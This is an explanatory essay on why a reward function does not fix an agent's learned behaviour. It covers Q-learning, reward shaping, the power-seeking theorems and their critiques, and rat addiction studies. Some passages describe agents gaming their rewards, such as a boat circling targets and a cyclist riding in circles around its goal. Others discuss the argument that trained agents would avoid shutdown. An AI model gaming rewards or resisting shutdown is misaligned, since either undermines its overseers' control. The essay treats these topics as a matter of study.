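# Why a fixed reward function does not determine what an agent learns to do

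## When a reward function does fix behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent learns what to do from numerical scores, without instructions or worked examples. The agent acts, receives a score, and becomes more or less likely to act that way again. Psychologists studied reinforcement in animals long before computer scientists borrowed the word. Both fields now use the same mathematics, which describes exactly how a program learns chess, because people wrote the code, but only roughly how a rat learns its way round a maze, where many of the details are disputed.

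The reward function is the rule that produces the numerical rewards. Mathematicians have worked out precise conditions under which this rule and the environment together determine which behaviour a learner will rate as best, given enough time. Animals and most interesting programs do not meet those conditions.

### A rat and a chess program

A hungry rat is at the junction of a small maze. If it turns left, it reaches a crumb. If it turns right, it enters a corridor, where it can turn back or walk on to a pile worth three crumbs. The junction and the corridor are situations, or "states", and the turns are actions. The environment is everything that responds to those actions, including the walls and the food. The reward function gives 1 for the crumb, 3 for the pile and 0 for anything else. In a live rat, brain circuits compute the reward.

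DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it started with random play and no knowledge of each game beyond its rules. Its reward function gave +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and nothing until the game ended.

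An agent that maximised only its next reward would always turn left for the crumb. Reinforcement learning algorithms instead aim to maximise the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, turning right for the pile is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and turning left is worth 1, so right is better. With γ = 0.3, turning right is worth only 0.9, so left is better. The maze and the reward function are the same in both cases.

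An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its actions. Many algorithms improve the policy using a value function, or critic, which is a learned estimate of the return to expect from a situation, or from an action in a situation. A value function is different from a reward function, though the two are easy to confuse. The corridor earns a reward of 0, but an experienced rat should value it at 3 because of what lies at the end. In chess, every position before the last earns a reward of 0, so in the middle of a game a player has only estimates to go by. AlphaZero gets its estimates from a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move (a rough policy) and a single number for the expected outcome.

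An agent's estimates improve only where it has experience, so it has to explore, that is, try actions whose results it does not yet know. Silver and colleagues add random noise to AlphaZero's move probabilities to make it explore. An agent with a model of its environment can also use model-based planning, which means predicting where actions would lead and judging the predicted outcomes, instead of repeating whatever earned reward before. AlphaZero has a perfect model, the rules of the game. In chess it searches about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the champion conventional program that it beat, searched 70 million. AlphaZero could manage with far fewer because its network picked out the promising ones.

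### A slot in the algorithm

The reward function occupies a slot. A reinforcement learning algorithm has a place for some rule that turns events into numbers, and it uses the numbers to adjust everything else. In AlphaZero's case, training adjusts the network so as to shrink this quantity:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the final score of a game and v is the network's forecast of it, so the first term penalises bad forecasts. The second pulls the network's move probabilities p towards π, the probabilities the search computed by looking ahead. The third keeps the network's parameters θ small. The reward function enters the formula only through z.

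So the reward function is not the agent's knowledge. AlphaZero's was complete before the first game, when the program moved at random, and it was no different after 700,000 training steps, when the program was beating Stockfish. Nor is it the agent's goal, at least not by definition. Textbooks do often call reward the agent's goal, and as a statement of the problem that a designer has set, this is harmless. As a statement about the trained agent it is a prediction, which may come out true or false. (Whether trained agents come to pursue reward as such is a further question again.)

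### Flipping the sign

Predicting behaviour from the reward function can still look very safe. Suppose a program like AlphaZero is trained on Reversi, also sold as Othello, in which the player with more discs at the end wins. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the program becomes very good at winning with enough practice. Swapping the two signs changes only a couple of characters in the code, but a program trained from scratch with the new scores becomes an expert at losing. Losing to an opponent who is also trying to lose takes skill, and this game, Anti-Reversi, has its own strategy. A disc in a corner can never be flipped, so players want corners in Reversi and avoid them in Anti-Reversi.

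This is a thought experiment, but its outcome is not much in doubt. Reversi with swapped scores and Anti-Reversi with ordinary scores are the same learning problem, with the same legal moves and the same score for each finished game, so an algorithm general enough to learn one has learned the other. AlphaZero's algorithm is general enough that Silver and colleagues used nearly identical settings for all three of their games. In chess, the program overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of its hundred games against Stockfish.

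There is some evidence that reward can lead very different learners to similar behaviour. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero independently discovered the twelve chess openings that people play most often in a large online database, and played each frequently during training. Human players developed their knowledge of chess over generations, while AlphaZero started from random play and trained against itself for a few hours. They had little in common apart from the rules and the goal of winning. Someone who looked only at board games could reasonably conclude that the reward function is what matters and the rest is engineering.

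### The guarantee

Christopher Watkins introduced the Q-learning algorithm in 1989. Watkins and Dayan proved in *Q-Learning* (1992) that, under certain conditions, the algorithm converges to the values of reward-maximising behaviour.

The algorithm keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. The entry estimates the return from taking that action there and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent acts, it lands in a new situation s′, receives a reward r, and changes a single entry. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, give the rule in a form that comes down to this:

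new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The bracketed term is a new estimate of the entry, based on the latest step. It adds the reward just received to the discounted value of a′, the action with the highest estimated value in the new situation. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards this estimate. The difference between the estimate and the old entry is the reward prediction error.

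If we apply this to the rat with α = ½, γ = 0.9 and every entry starting at 0, the entry for walking on rises to 1.5 the first time the rat turns right and walks on. The entry for the right turn stays at 0, because the corridor's entries were still 0 when the rat entered it. On later trips the value of the food spreads back to the right turn, whose entry rises to 0.675 on the second trip and 1.35 on the third. That is already more than the left turn can ever be worth, and the entry climbs towards 2.7 with further trips.

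Watkins and Dayan showed that every entry in the table approaches its correct value, with probability 1, provided that the following hold.

- The environment is finite and unchanging. There are limited numbers of situations and actions, and the odds of what follows an action depend only on the present situation. (Rewards must also stay within some bound.)
- The agent tries every action in every situation, and goes on doing so without end.
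- The learning steps shrink, but not too fast. For each entry the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to something finite; ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on will do. The infinite sum lets experience overcome any starting guess, and the finite one lets chance variation average out. If the rates halve each time instead (½, ¼, ⅛), about 29% of the starting guess survives for ever.
- Each case has its own entry in the table, so that learning about one disturbs no other.

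The theorem applies to the table, not to how the agent behaves while it learns. An agent that must keep trying everything keeps making deliberate mistakes. In a standard teaching example, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, and explores with a random move about one time in ten. Q-learning settles on the short path along the edge, which would be the best route if the agent never moved at random, but its random moves keep sending it over the cliff. With the same reward function, a related algorithm called Sarsa allows for its own random moves, so it learns to walk further from the edge and collects more reward.

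The proof also shows that, before its values converge, the table tracks an imaginary world defined by the agent's past experience. Watkins and Dayan picture each experience as a card that records the situation, the action, the reward, the next situation and the learning rate. The cards are stacked in order, with the starting guesses on the bottom one. An agent acting in this world searches down from the top for the first card that matches its situation and action, then tosses a coin whose chance of heads is that card's learning rate. On heads, it collects the card's reward and moves to the next situation recorded there, keeping only the cards beneath. On tails, it searches further down for another match. If it reaches the bottom card, it collects the starting guess and the game stops.

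At every stage of learning, the entries in the agent's table are exactly the best attainable returns in this card world, which is built from the agent's experience. Regehr and Ayoub prove this for any history of experience, however lopsided. The conditions on exploration and learning rates are needed only in the second half of the proof, to show that the card world converges to the real one.

Suppose the rat happens to turn left on its first trial. Its entry for left rises to 0.5, while its entry for right stays at 0. If the rat always follows the highest entry, it will keep turning left for the rest of its life. Its deck will contain only left turns, so the crumb will be the best reward in it. The reward function still assigns 3 to the pile, but the rat never turns right and so never receives that reward.

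### Where the conditions fail

An agent can easily explore a maze with two turnings exhaustively, but an animal with just a hundred light sensors, each on or off, can register 2¹⁰⁰ situations, more than 10³⁰. A rat that lives for two years has only about 63 million seconds in which to visit them. Chess and shogi are also too large to explore exhaustively. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, gives about 10⁴⁷ positions for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi. AlphaZero trained on fewer than three billion chess positions, in 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each.

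In any complex environment, an agent cannot try every action in every situation, and keeping a separate table entry for each combination is also impractical. The table would be too large to store, and even if it could be stored, nearly all its entries would still hold starting guesses. The agent has to generalise instead, letting experience in one situation change its estimates for others. A neural network does this automatically, because all its estimates depend on the same parameters. But Watkins and Dayan note that Q-learning may not converge correctly when something other than a look-up table holds the values. The trained agent may then maximise reward, come close, or do something else, and finding out which requires examining the particular algorithm and training.

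An agent can correct its estimates only from rewards it has already received. Two agents' estimates can match the reward function perfectly in every situation they have met and still differ in one that neither has seen, because their networks or histories led them to generalise differently. The reward function assigns a value to the new situation too, but an agent receives that reward only after choosing to go there. After some mistakes, such as walking off a real cliff, the agent has no further trial in which to use what it learned.

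An agent can still learn to perform well when the conditions for a guarantee aren't met. AlphaZero meets hardly any of them (even its opponent changes as it learns, because it plays against itself), yet it plays superb chess. But unmet conditions do less harm in board games than in ordinary life. AlphaZero has the exact rules to plan with and can play as many games as its makers will pay for. Losing a game does it no lasting damage, and after training it faces the same game it trained on. These advantages are much of why the sign-flip example is persuasive.

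### Three claims about reward

People who argue about whether "reward determines behaviour" are often defending different claims. The weakest is that reward influences behaviour. The sign flip shows this, and hardly anyone disputes it.

A stronger proposition is that reward and environment together fix the best behaviour. This is true as well, at least in the finite, unchanging worlds of the theorem, once somebody has chosen a discount factor. The correct values, written Q*, have to satisfy

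Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × [average of max Q*(s′, a′) over the situations s′ that may follow]

and Regehr and Ayoub show that this equation has exactly one solution. Several policies may tie for best, as Watkins and Dayan point out, but the values are unique. The average in the bracket depends on the odds of each next situation, and those odds belong to the environment. Without them there is no equation to solve.

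Reward alone does not fix what an agent actually does. In a counterpart to the sign flip, Silver and colleagues kept AlphaZero's scores for winning and losing, changed the rules of the game, and got a chess player, a shogi player and a Go player. Even when the environment is also fixed, an agent's actual behaviour can differ from the best behaviour. The rat that turns left all its life has the same reward function, maze and discount factor as the rat that finds the pile.

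## How the environment changes what one reward function favours

Even a perfect learner's behaviour depends on its environment. Such a learner tries everything, forgets nothing and always finds the best policy, but that policy is only the best of those the environment allows. This dependence is therefore separate from poor exploration, which could explain the behaviour of the rat that always turned left and never learned where the other turning led.

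### The Bellman equation

The equation for Q* in the last section is one form of the Bellman optimality equation, which has its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman. Another form gives the value of a whole situation, not of one action in it:

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V*(s′) ]

- V*(s) is the return an agent can expect from situation s if it acts as well as possible from there on.
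- r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and γ is the discount factor, as before.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to situation s′. The sign Σ means adding up the values of all the situations that might follow, each multiplied by its probability, so the result is an average.
- "Max over a" means taking the action that makes the bracket largest.

The reward function appears in the equation only as r, while the environment determines both P and the actions available to the agent. V* appears on both sides of the equation because the value of a situation depends on the situations it can lead to. In a simple case, one can start at the end, where future rewards are easy to add up, and work backwards.

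### A bush and a job

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each sweet taste and 0 for everything else, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its world contains a bush that yields one sweet berry per step for ever. The return from staying at the bush is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. No other option has a higher return, so the agent stays.

Now add a job, with five unpaid steps and then three sweets per step for ever. Once the pay has started, the job is worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30. One step earlier it is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, and going back through the other unpaid steps gives 24.3, 21.9, 19.7 and 17.7. Leaving the bush is therefore worth 17.7, against 10 for staying, and the best policy is to leave at once. (Eating one more berry first gives 1 + 0.9 × 17.7 = 16.9, which is slightly worse.)

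An observer might call the agent lazy in one world, where it eats all day, and hardworking in the other, where it puts up with hardship for the sake of the future. The reward function is the same in both worlds and contains nothing about work.

With a discount factor of 0.7, the bush is worth 3.3 and the job only 1.7, so the agent stays where it is. The job becomes the better choice once the discount factor rises above about 0.80. How patiently an agent should act also depends on its environment, because a risk of death has the same effect as a lower discount factor. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has a 22% chance of dying at every step. Each future reward counts only if the agent lives to collect it, so its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.78, or about 0.7, and it should stay at the bush too.

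Small changes to the job can also change the best policy. With ten unpaid steps, the job is still worth slightly more than the bush (10.5 against 10), but with eleven it is worth less (9.4). Suppose instead that after the five unpaid steps the employer hires only half the applicants and the rest get nothing ever again. Leaving the bush is then worth 8.9, so the agent should stay. If rejected applicants can return to the bush for good, leaving is worth 11.8 and is again the best policy. The option to return therefore affects whether the agent should leave, even though an agent that gets the job never uses it.

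### Different rewards, same behaviour

So one reward function can favour different behaviour in different worlds. Even someone who knows the world and watches a perfect agent cannot infer its rewards, because many reward functions favour the same behaviour.

Doubling every reward, for instance, changes nothing about which policy is best. A less obvious case is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the formula:

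new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ, the "potential", can be any function that assigns a number to each situation (zero where the task ends). Each move earns an extra reward equal to the discounted potential of the situation it leads to, minus the potential of the one it leaves. Over a whole path, these extra rewards cancel except for −Φ of the starting situation, because what the agent gains by arriving in a situation equals, after discounting, what it loses by leaving. This remainder is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change.

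Shaped rewards can look very strange. In the world with the job, let the potential of each situation be its value V*, which is 17.7 at the bush and rises to 30 in the paid job. The new reward for eating a berry is 1 + 0.9 × 17.7 − 17.7, or about −0.77. The reward for leaving is 0, as it is for every unpaid step, and the three sweets per step at the end also bring 0 (3 + 27 − 30). This reward function penalises eating at the bush and never gives a positive reward for sweets, yet it has the same best policy as a reward of 1 per sweet. Engineers shape rewards to make learning easier, and this one is much easier to learn from because an agent that looked only one step ahead would already choose correctly.

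Skalse and colleagues identified all the changes to a reward function that leave the best policies the same, and these include more than shaping. One can give the states any new values, as long as the rewards make the best actions achieve exactly those values and the other actions fall short of them by any amount. A perfect agent's behaviour therefore reveals which actions are best for it, but not by how much.

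This matters for inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour. Suppose an observer sees the agent at its bush in the world without a job. Either a reward for sweet tastes or a reward for sitting near bushes would explain the behaviour. The observer can use either to predict what the agent does next as long as nothing changes, but when the job appears, one of the two predictions is wrong.

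Skalse and colleagues proved a strong version of this. If someone infers a reward function in one environment and uses it in another, the inferred reward may take any value wherever actions have different consequences in the two. The theorem covers any data that could be computed from the agent's Q-values, including its optimal policy. It assumes that rewards can depend on the situation an action leads to, and the ambiguity is smaller for simpler reward functions. They suggest collecting data from several environments. This would have helped in the example above, where observing the agent once in the world with the job would have resolved the ambiguity.

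Several policies can also tie for best under one reward function. If two identical bushes stand side by side, any way of dividing the day between them is optimal. In chess, AlphaZero scores a forced mate in three moves and a forced mate in fifty equally, because both end in +1 and the program does not discount. The Bellman equation does not break the tie, so which one a program plays depends on its learning algorithm, its history or chance.

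### Keeping options open

If many reward functions favour the same behaviour, it might be possible to predict something about an agent without knowing its rewards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some aims, such as staying in existence and gathering resources, help with almost any goal, and that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue them. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a mathematical version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

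A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), illustrates the argument with Pac-Man at a fork. A ghost kills him if he goes left, and he can reach either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to death, cherry and apple in six ways. Death has the highest reward in two of them, and one of the fruits has it in the other four. Any three different numbers give the same count. So "most" reward functions favour going right, although none of them contains a separate reward for survival.

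The general theorem is about an agent choosing between two actions that lead to separate parts of its world. Suppose one part contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the other, with only the names of the situations changed. If we shuffle any reward function's rewards among the situations in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the part with more options as favour the part with fewer, whatever the discount factor.

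Turner and colleagues also define the "power" of a situation as, roughly, the best return an agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions. If the reward of each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of ½, because the agent can only stay there and the average reward is ½. If the agent can choose between two places to stay, the power is ⅔, because the larger of two random numbers is ⅔ on average.

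The agent's patience matters here, as it did in the bush example. Turner's informal account of the theory, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, describes an agent that can take candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Half of all random reward functions favour waiting if the agent cares only about the next step, but two thirds do if it cares a great deal about the future, because two of the three final outcomes require waiting. However, most reward functions can also favour having fewer options. In a small world from the same account, with rewards drawn from a lopsided distribution, about 91% of reward functions favour the path that leaves the agent with no further choices.

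The theorem is solid as a statement about what reward functions favour, but it is harder to use for predicting what real agents do. Turner and colleagues list several of the difficulties themselves. Their worlds are finite, the agents see everything relevant, and the policies are optimal, whereas learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, even when they are better than any human's. The theorem's "most" also gives every shuffling of the rewards equal weight, but people who design reward functions don't choose them at random.

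Turner and Tadepalli showed that the counting argument does not require the agent to be optimal. It requires only that the agent's decision procedure be "retargetable". A procedure that takes a setting as input, such as a reward function, is retargetable if every setting that leads the agent to the smaller set of outcomes can be rearranged into one that leads it to the larger set. If each such setting can be rearranged in n ways that do this, and no two rearrangements produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. A perfect maximiser is retargetable, and so is a procedure that picks outcomes at random, but a procedure that always walks into the ghost is not.

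In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extend the argument to an agent that has finished training and meets a new situation in which it could shut down. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a place the agent could return to repeatedly would not change any reward it received in training. The agent's training data therefore fits both versions, which is the same problem the observer at the bush faced. A patient agent has more to gain from a place it can revisit than from a shutdown that happens once, so under their assumptions the trained agent is still likely to avoid shutdown.

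A more basic objection is that counting reward functions reveals very little about which ones an agent is likely to have. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of possible preference orderings that favour crime. But it does not make the person more likely to commit one, because upbringing and moral learning did not shape the person's actual preferences at random.

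Thorstad also shows how easily the count can change by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. If real agents would go there, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if they would recognise that counting sheep is much the same as being off, the number of states is not a good guide to what they would do. This objection seems right, and it is hard to see how a counting argument could avoid it without assuming something about which differences between situations the agent cares about.

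Turner later judged the theory more harshly than most of its critics did. In a May 2023 note at the top of the informal account, Turner wrote that the theory's technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that there is some truth in the convergence thesis, but that it predicts nothing in the many situations where no sensible notion of power ranks the agent's options. Tarsney expects the thesis to be more useful where an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

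### Rewards for means

Potential-based shaping gives an agent credit for progress and takes the credit back when the agent moves on or retreats. If designers leave out the second part, the agent can learn to collect the same credit repeatedly instead of finishing the task. In one boat-racing game, the agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle through the same targets without finishing a lap. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that earned reward for moving closer to its destination and learned to ride in circles around it without arriving.

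*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) mentions both cases and reduces the problem to a world with three states. In the "common" state the reward is 0. The agent can try to leave this state, but each attempt has only a small chance of success. If it succeeds, it reaches a "means" state, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or go on to the "end" state, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The agent's performance is its average reward per step.

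Suppose M is 100 and the agent needs 100 attempts on average to leave the common state. A full round then takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do. Now suppose a different reward function is correct except that it gives 5 instead of −1 for the means. Under this function, repeating the full round earns only about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5. A perfect learner therefore goes to the means and stays there forever. Under the original function, it gets −1 at every step, the worst possible result in this environment.

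Their theorem covers reward functions that mix the true reward with the true value, V*, so that a state earns some reward merely for leading to good things. However small the share of value in the mixture, the agent will get stuck if M is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. They proved this only for the three-state world, but they expect something similar wherever the big rewards are hard to revisit and some useful stepping stone is easy to revisit. As an example, they point to an agent that learned the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward function inferred from human feedback. The agent had to pass a ladder on the way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

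Marklund and colleagues cite work by Singh, Lewis and Barto, who found that evolved reward functions often reward means as well as ends, because that speeds up learning. Biologists use the same idea to explain why animals seem to have built-in desires for food and play, which are only indirectly connected with genetic fitness. An animal rewarded only for fitness, for example when a grandchild was born, would starve before it learned to eat.

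But a means is only useful in some environments. The means that evolution built into an animal's reward function are ones that worked where its ancestors lived. Sweetness was a good sign of ripe fruit, and fruit was so scarce that an animal could hardly eat too much of it. In a town with a sweet shop, the same taste is available at every step, which is the condition under which the three-state agent gets stuck. The shop changes what the reward function favours, even though the reward function stays the same. The comparison with the three-state agent is loose, since people get full and bored and the agent does not.

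### Rats, drugs and company

Addictive drugs are an easy way to get reward without the benefits that once came with it, and researchers have often asked how much an animal's surroundings affect whether it takes them. The most famous study is Rat Park. From 1978 onwards, the psychologist Bruce Alexander and colleagues compared rats that lived alone in cages with rats that lived together in a large, furnished enclosure. Both groups could drink a morphine solution or plain water, and the caged rats drank more of the morphine. The groups were small, and later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success.

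The idea behind Rat Park remains plausible, partly because ordinary laboratory cages are unnatural places for a rat to live. *Social Determinants of Inter-Individual Variability and Vulnerability* (Faure, Fayad and colleagues, 2022) notes that laboratories usually keep rats in pairs, while wild rats live in sizeable colonies. Two reviews report broadly similar patterns. *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors* reports that isolation and defeat by other animals generally increase later intake of amphetamine, cocaine, alcohol and heroin. *Animal models in psychedelic research* cites evidence that more stimulating housing weakens the rewarding effects of cocaine, fentanyl and alcohol.

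Even a reliable effect of housing would be hard to interpret. A rat in a colony has other things to do than take drugs, just as the agent with the job had something to do besides eat berries. It has also learned different things from living a different life. And the drug may be less rewarding to it, even with the same reward function, because the innate function depends on the animal's condition (food is more rewarding to a hungry rat, and company may be more rewarding to a lonely one). Any mixture of these explanations could account for a difference in morphine drinking between two kinds of housing.

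Moving animals partway through an experiment helps to separate the effect of their current surroundings from the effect of what they learned earlier. *Social isolation enhances cued-reinstatement of sucrose and nicotine seeking* describes experiments in which rats were trained to respond for sugar pellets or nicotine. Each experiment used 32 rats, half living alone and half in groups. The experimenters then moved half the isolated rats in with a companion and isolated half of the others, which gave about eight rats per condition. Isolation made the rats respond more when a cue for the reward came back, and a return to company reversed the effect. This suggests that the current surroundings mattered more than anything the rats had learned while alone, though eight rats per condition is a small sample.

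Other housing studies find little effect. In *The effect of adolescent social isolation on vulnerability for methamphetamine addiction behaviours*, female rats that had spent adolescence alone worked about as hard for methamphetamine as rats housed in groups. Both sets of rats also took similar amounts overall, but the difference in intake fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), and an experiment with about thirty rats could easily miss a real effect.

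Company does not always protect against drug use. The review *Is It Possible to Shift from Down to Top Rank?* reports that rats living in pairs take more cocaine if both can get the drug and less if only one can. *Social Contact Reinforces Cocaine Self-Administration in Young Adult Male Rats* presents evidence that a partner's presence during a session may itself encourage drug taking, but the rats had no inactive lever, so the experimenters could not tell how far a partner made them more active in general. The effect of company seems to depend on whether it comes with the drug or instead of it. In *The Double Facets of Social Behavior in Drug Addiction*, El Rawas and Venniro (2022) similarly write that company as an alternative to the drug tends to protect both animals and people, while social stress and peer pressure encourage drug use.

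Letting the same rat choose is a cleaner way to study alternatives. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues reported that rats chose the company of another rat over drugs. *What does a dollar mean to you?*, an article on using rewards to treat addiction, describes a 2021 study by Venniro's group in which rats that had been taking cocaine could also press a lever for access to another rat. All of them chose the other rat every time, unless company came after a long delay or with a punishment. These exceptions fit the Bellman equation well, because a delay discounts the value of company and a punishment subtracts from its reward. Either can make the drug the better choice even though the rat's reward function hasn't changed.

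These experiments do not reveal what the rats' reward function is. Choosing company over cocaine shows only which option ranked higher in that apparatus, at that dose and after that delay, not whether the rats were weighing up the future or repeating whatever had recently felt good. The result also does not extend to every drug. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, rats preferred alcohol to company, even when the company was a rat they had never met. The experimenters then kept some of the rats alone for at least two weeks. These rats responded for company about 31 times in the later sessions, compared with about 14 times for rats housed in groups, but they still chose the alcohol.

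## What the brain's innate reward circuits can detect

Watching which lever a rat presses does not reveal its reward function, but neuroscientists can look for that function directly in the brain. Unlike AlphaZero's reward function, which is a rule in a program, an animal's is a set of circuits. Many of the known circuits lie in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, and in the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord.

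### From the body to a reward

These circuits take in signals from the body and the senses and produce several kinds of response at once. In the online essay *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, uses hunger as an example. When an animal is short of food, the circuits produce a feeling of hunger, make food more rewarding, slow growth, lower fertility and dull pain. If the animal then eats something sweet, taste signals reach the medulla, part of the brainstem, where other circuits combine them with information about the state of the body. Some of the response is reflex, such as releasing saliva and digestive enzymes, and the rest is reward, which changes what the animal is likely to do next time.

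Other circuits act without any learning. A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a bird diving at it, and a detector in the mouse's brainstem seems to connect directly to a circuit that makes the mouse run. A mouse that had to learn this response by trial and error might be killed before it learned.

Experimenters can also trigger single drives artificially. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) lists experiments on rodents in which stimulating particular groups of cells produced thirst, itch, nausea, a hunger for air or a state like social isolation. In a few human patients, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity. These cases suggest that these regions handle more than food and pain, though they do not show that ordinary shame begins in the hypothalamus.

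### A steering part and a learning part

Byrnes has built a theory of the whole brain around these circuits. It divides the brain into a "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and a "Learning Subsystem", which makes up more than 90% of brain volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and striatum.

The learning part learns from scratch. Its learning rules and general layout are innate, but its connections start out more or less random, so its outputs are useless at first. The steering part is mostly hardwired and supplies the rewards and other training signals. It plays the same role as the reward slot in AlphaZero's algorithm. On this view, a squirrel's cortex and a human's use similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts and the human's might reward gaining status. The example is oversimplified, as Byrnes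 says, but it illustrates the theory.

Cell types provide some evidence for the division. Researchers recently mapped the entire mouse brain by sorting its cells by which genes are active in them, and found thousands of types. Most neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum, but the greatest variety is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Chen and Macosko argue that a general-purpose learner can grow by repeating the same few components, much as engineers enlarge a neural network without changing its code. The steering part has to handle many special cases. Swallowing alone requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order and in time with breathing, and a circuit that controls this has little other use.

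This fits the hypothesis but is only a weak test of it, because swallowing and breathing would need special circuits even if the hypothalamus and brainstem played no part in training the cortex. The paper is also not independent support, since Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing.

*Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain* (Leopold and Averbeck, 2022) similarly describes the hypothalamus as a tutor and the telencephalon, which includes the cortex, as its student, but with a different emphasis. In the simplest version of the idea, the hypothalamus sends the telencephalon no signals. It makes a young animal suckle, play and explore, and the animal's brain learns from the experiences that follow. For example, a newborn that suckles because of an innate drive also learns its mother's smell. Leopold and Averbeck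 think the real arrangement is more interactive, and they describe several pathways from the hypothalamus to the telencephalon. But even the simple version matters for predicting behaviour, because an innate drive can shape what an animal learns by changing what happens to it, as well as by scoring the results.

An obvious objection is that the two-part hypothesis resembles the "triune brain", a 1960s theory in which evolution stacked a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one. Neuroscientists have abandoned that theory, and Byrnes agrees that it was wrong. His reply, which seems fair, is that the two-part hypothesis does not need the theory's evolutionary story, because the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both parts.

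The boundary between Byrnes's steering and learning parts is a harder problem. The review *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* describes a network for parenting that runs through the hypothalamus, midbrain, cortex and extended amygdala, so even a fairly stereotyped instinct involves both parts. Chen and Macosko put the pallidum, a structure deep in the forebrain, in the steering part, while Byrnes assigns most of the surrounding structures to the learning part. Leopold and Averbeck note that in primates the basic components of the telencephalon, which includes the cortex, are already in place at birth, as are the connections between them. Byrnes's theory allows for an innate layout but leaves open how much that layout determines in advance.

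The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details" in the magazine Asterisk, so it is best treated as a useful hypothesis. The problem it raises about detection would remain even if the boundary turned out to be elsewhere.

### What a hardwired detector can recognise

An innate reward circuit can respond only to signals that reach it, and the detectors that researchers have found are often crude. Salay, Tsao and Anderson (2025), in *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, stimulated certain hypothalamic neurons in male mice. The mice became more likely to mount other mice and three-dimensional dummies, and the mounting depended on touch but not on sight. *Visual recognition of social signals by a tectothalamic neural circuit* maps a circuit that zebrafish use to recognise other fish. It responds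 even to a dot, if the dot moves in short bursts as a fish does. The study also found brain areas that responded only to real fish.

Human newborns prefer to look at faces. Leopold and Averbeck discuss the hypothesis that the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain, directs newborns' attention. In adult macaques, some neurons there respond very quickly to face-like patterns.

Detectors like these are possible because their inputs arrive in predictable places. Nerve fibres from the eye reach the superior colliculus in much the same way in every member of a species, so genes can specify a circuit there that detects a simple pattern of light. The visual cortex may also learn to represent expanding dark shapes, but which neurons will represent them is not fixed in advance, so genes cannot specify a connection from those neurons to the circuit for running away. Byrnes thinks this is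 why mammals have two visual systems, an arrangement other writers have seen as a sign of clumsy evolution.

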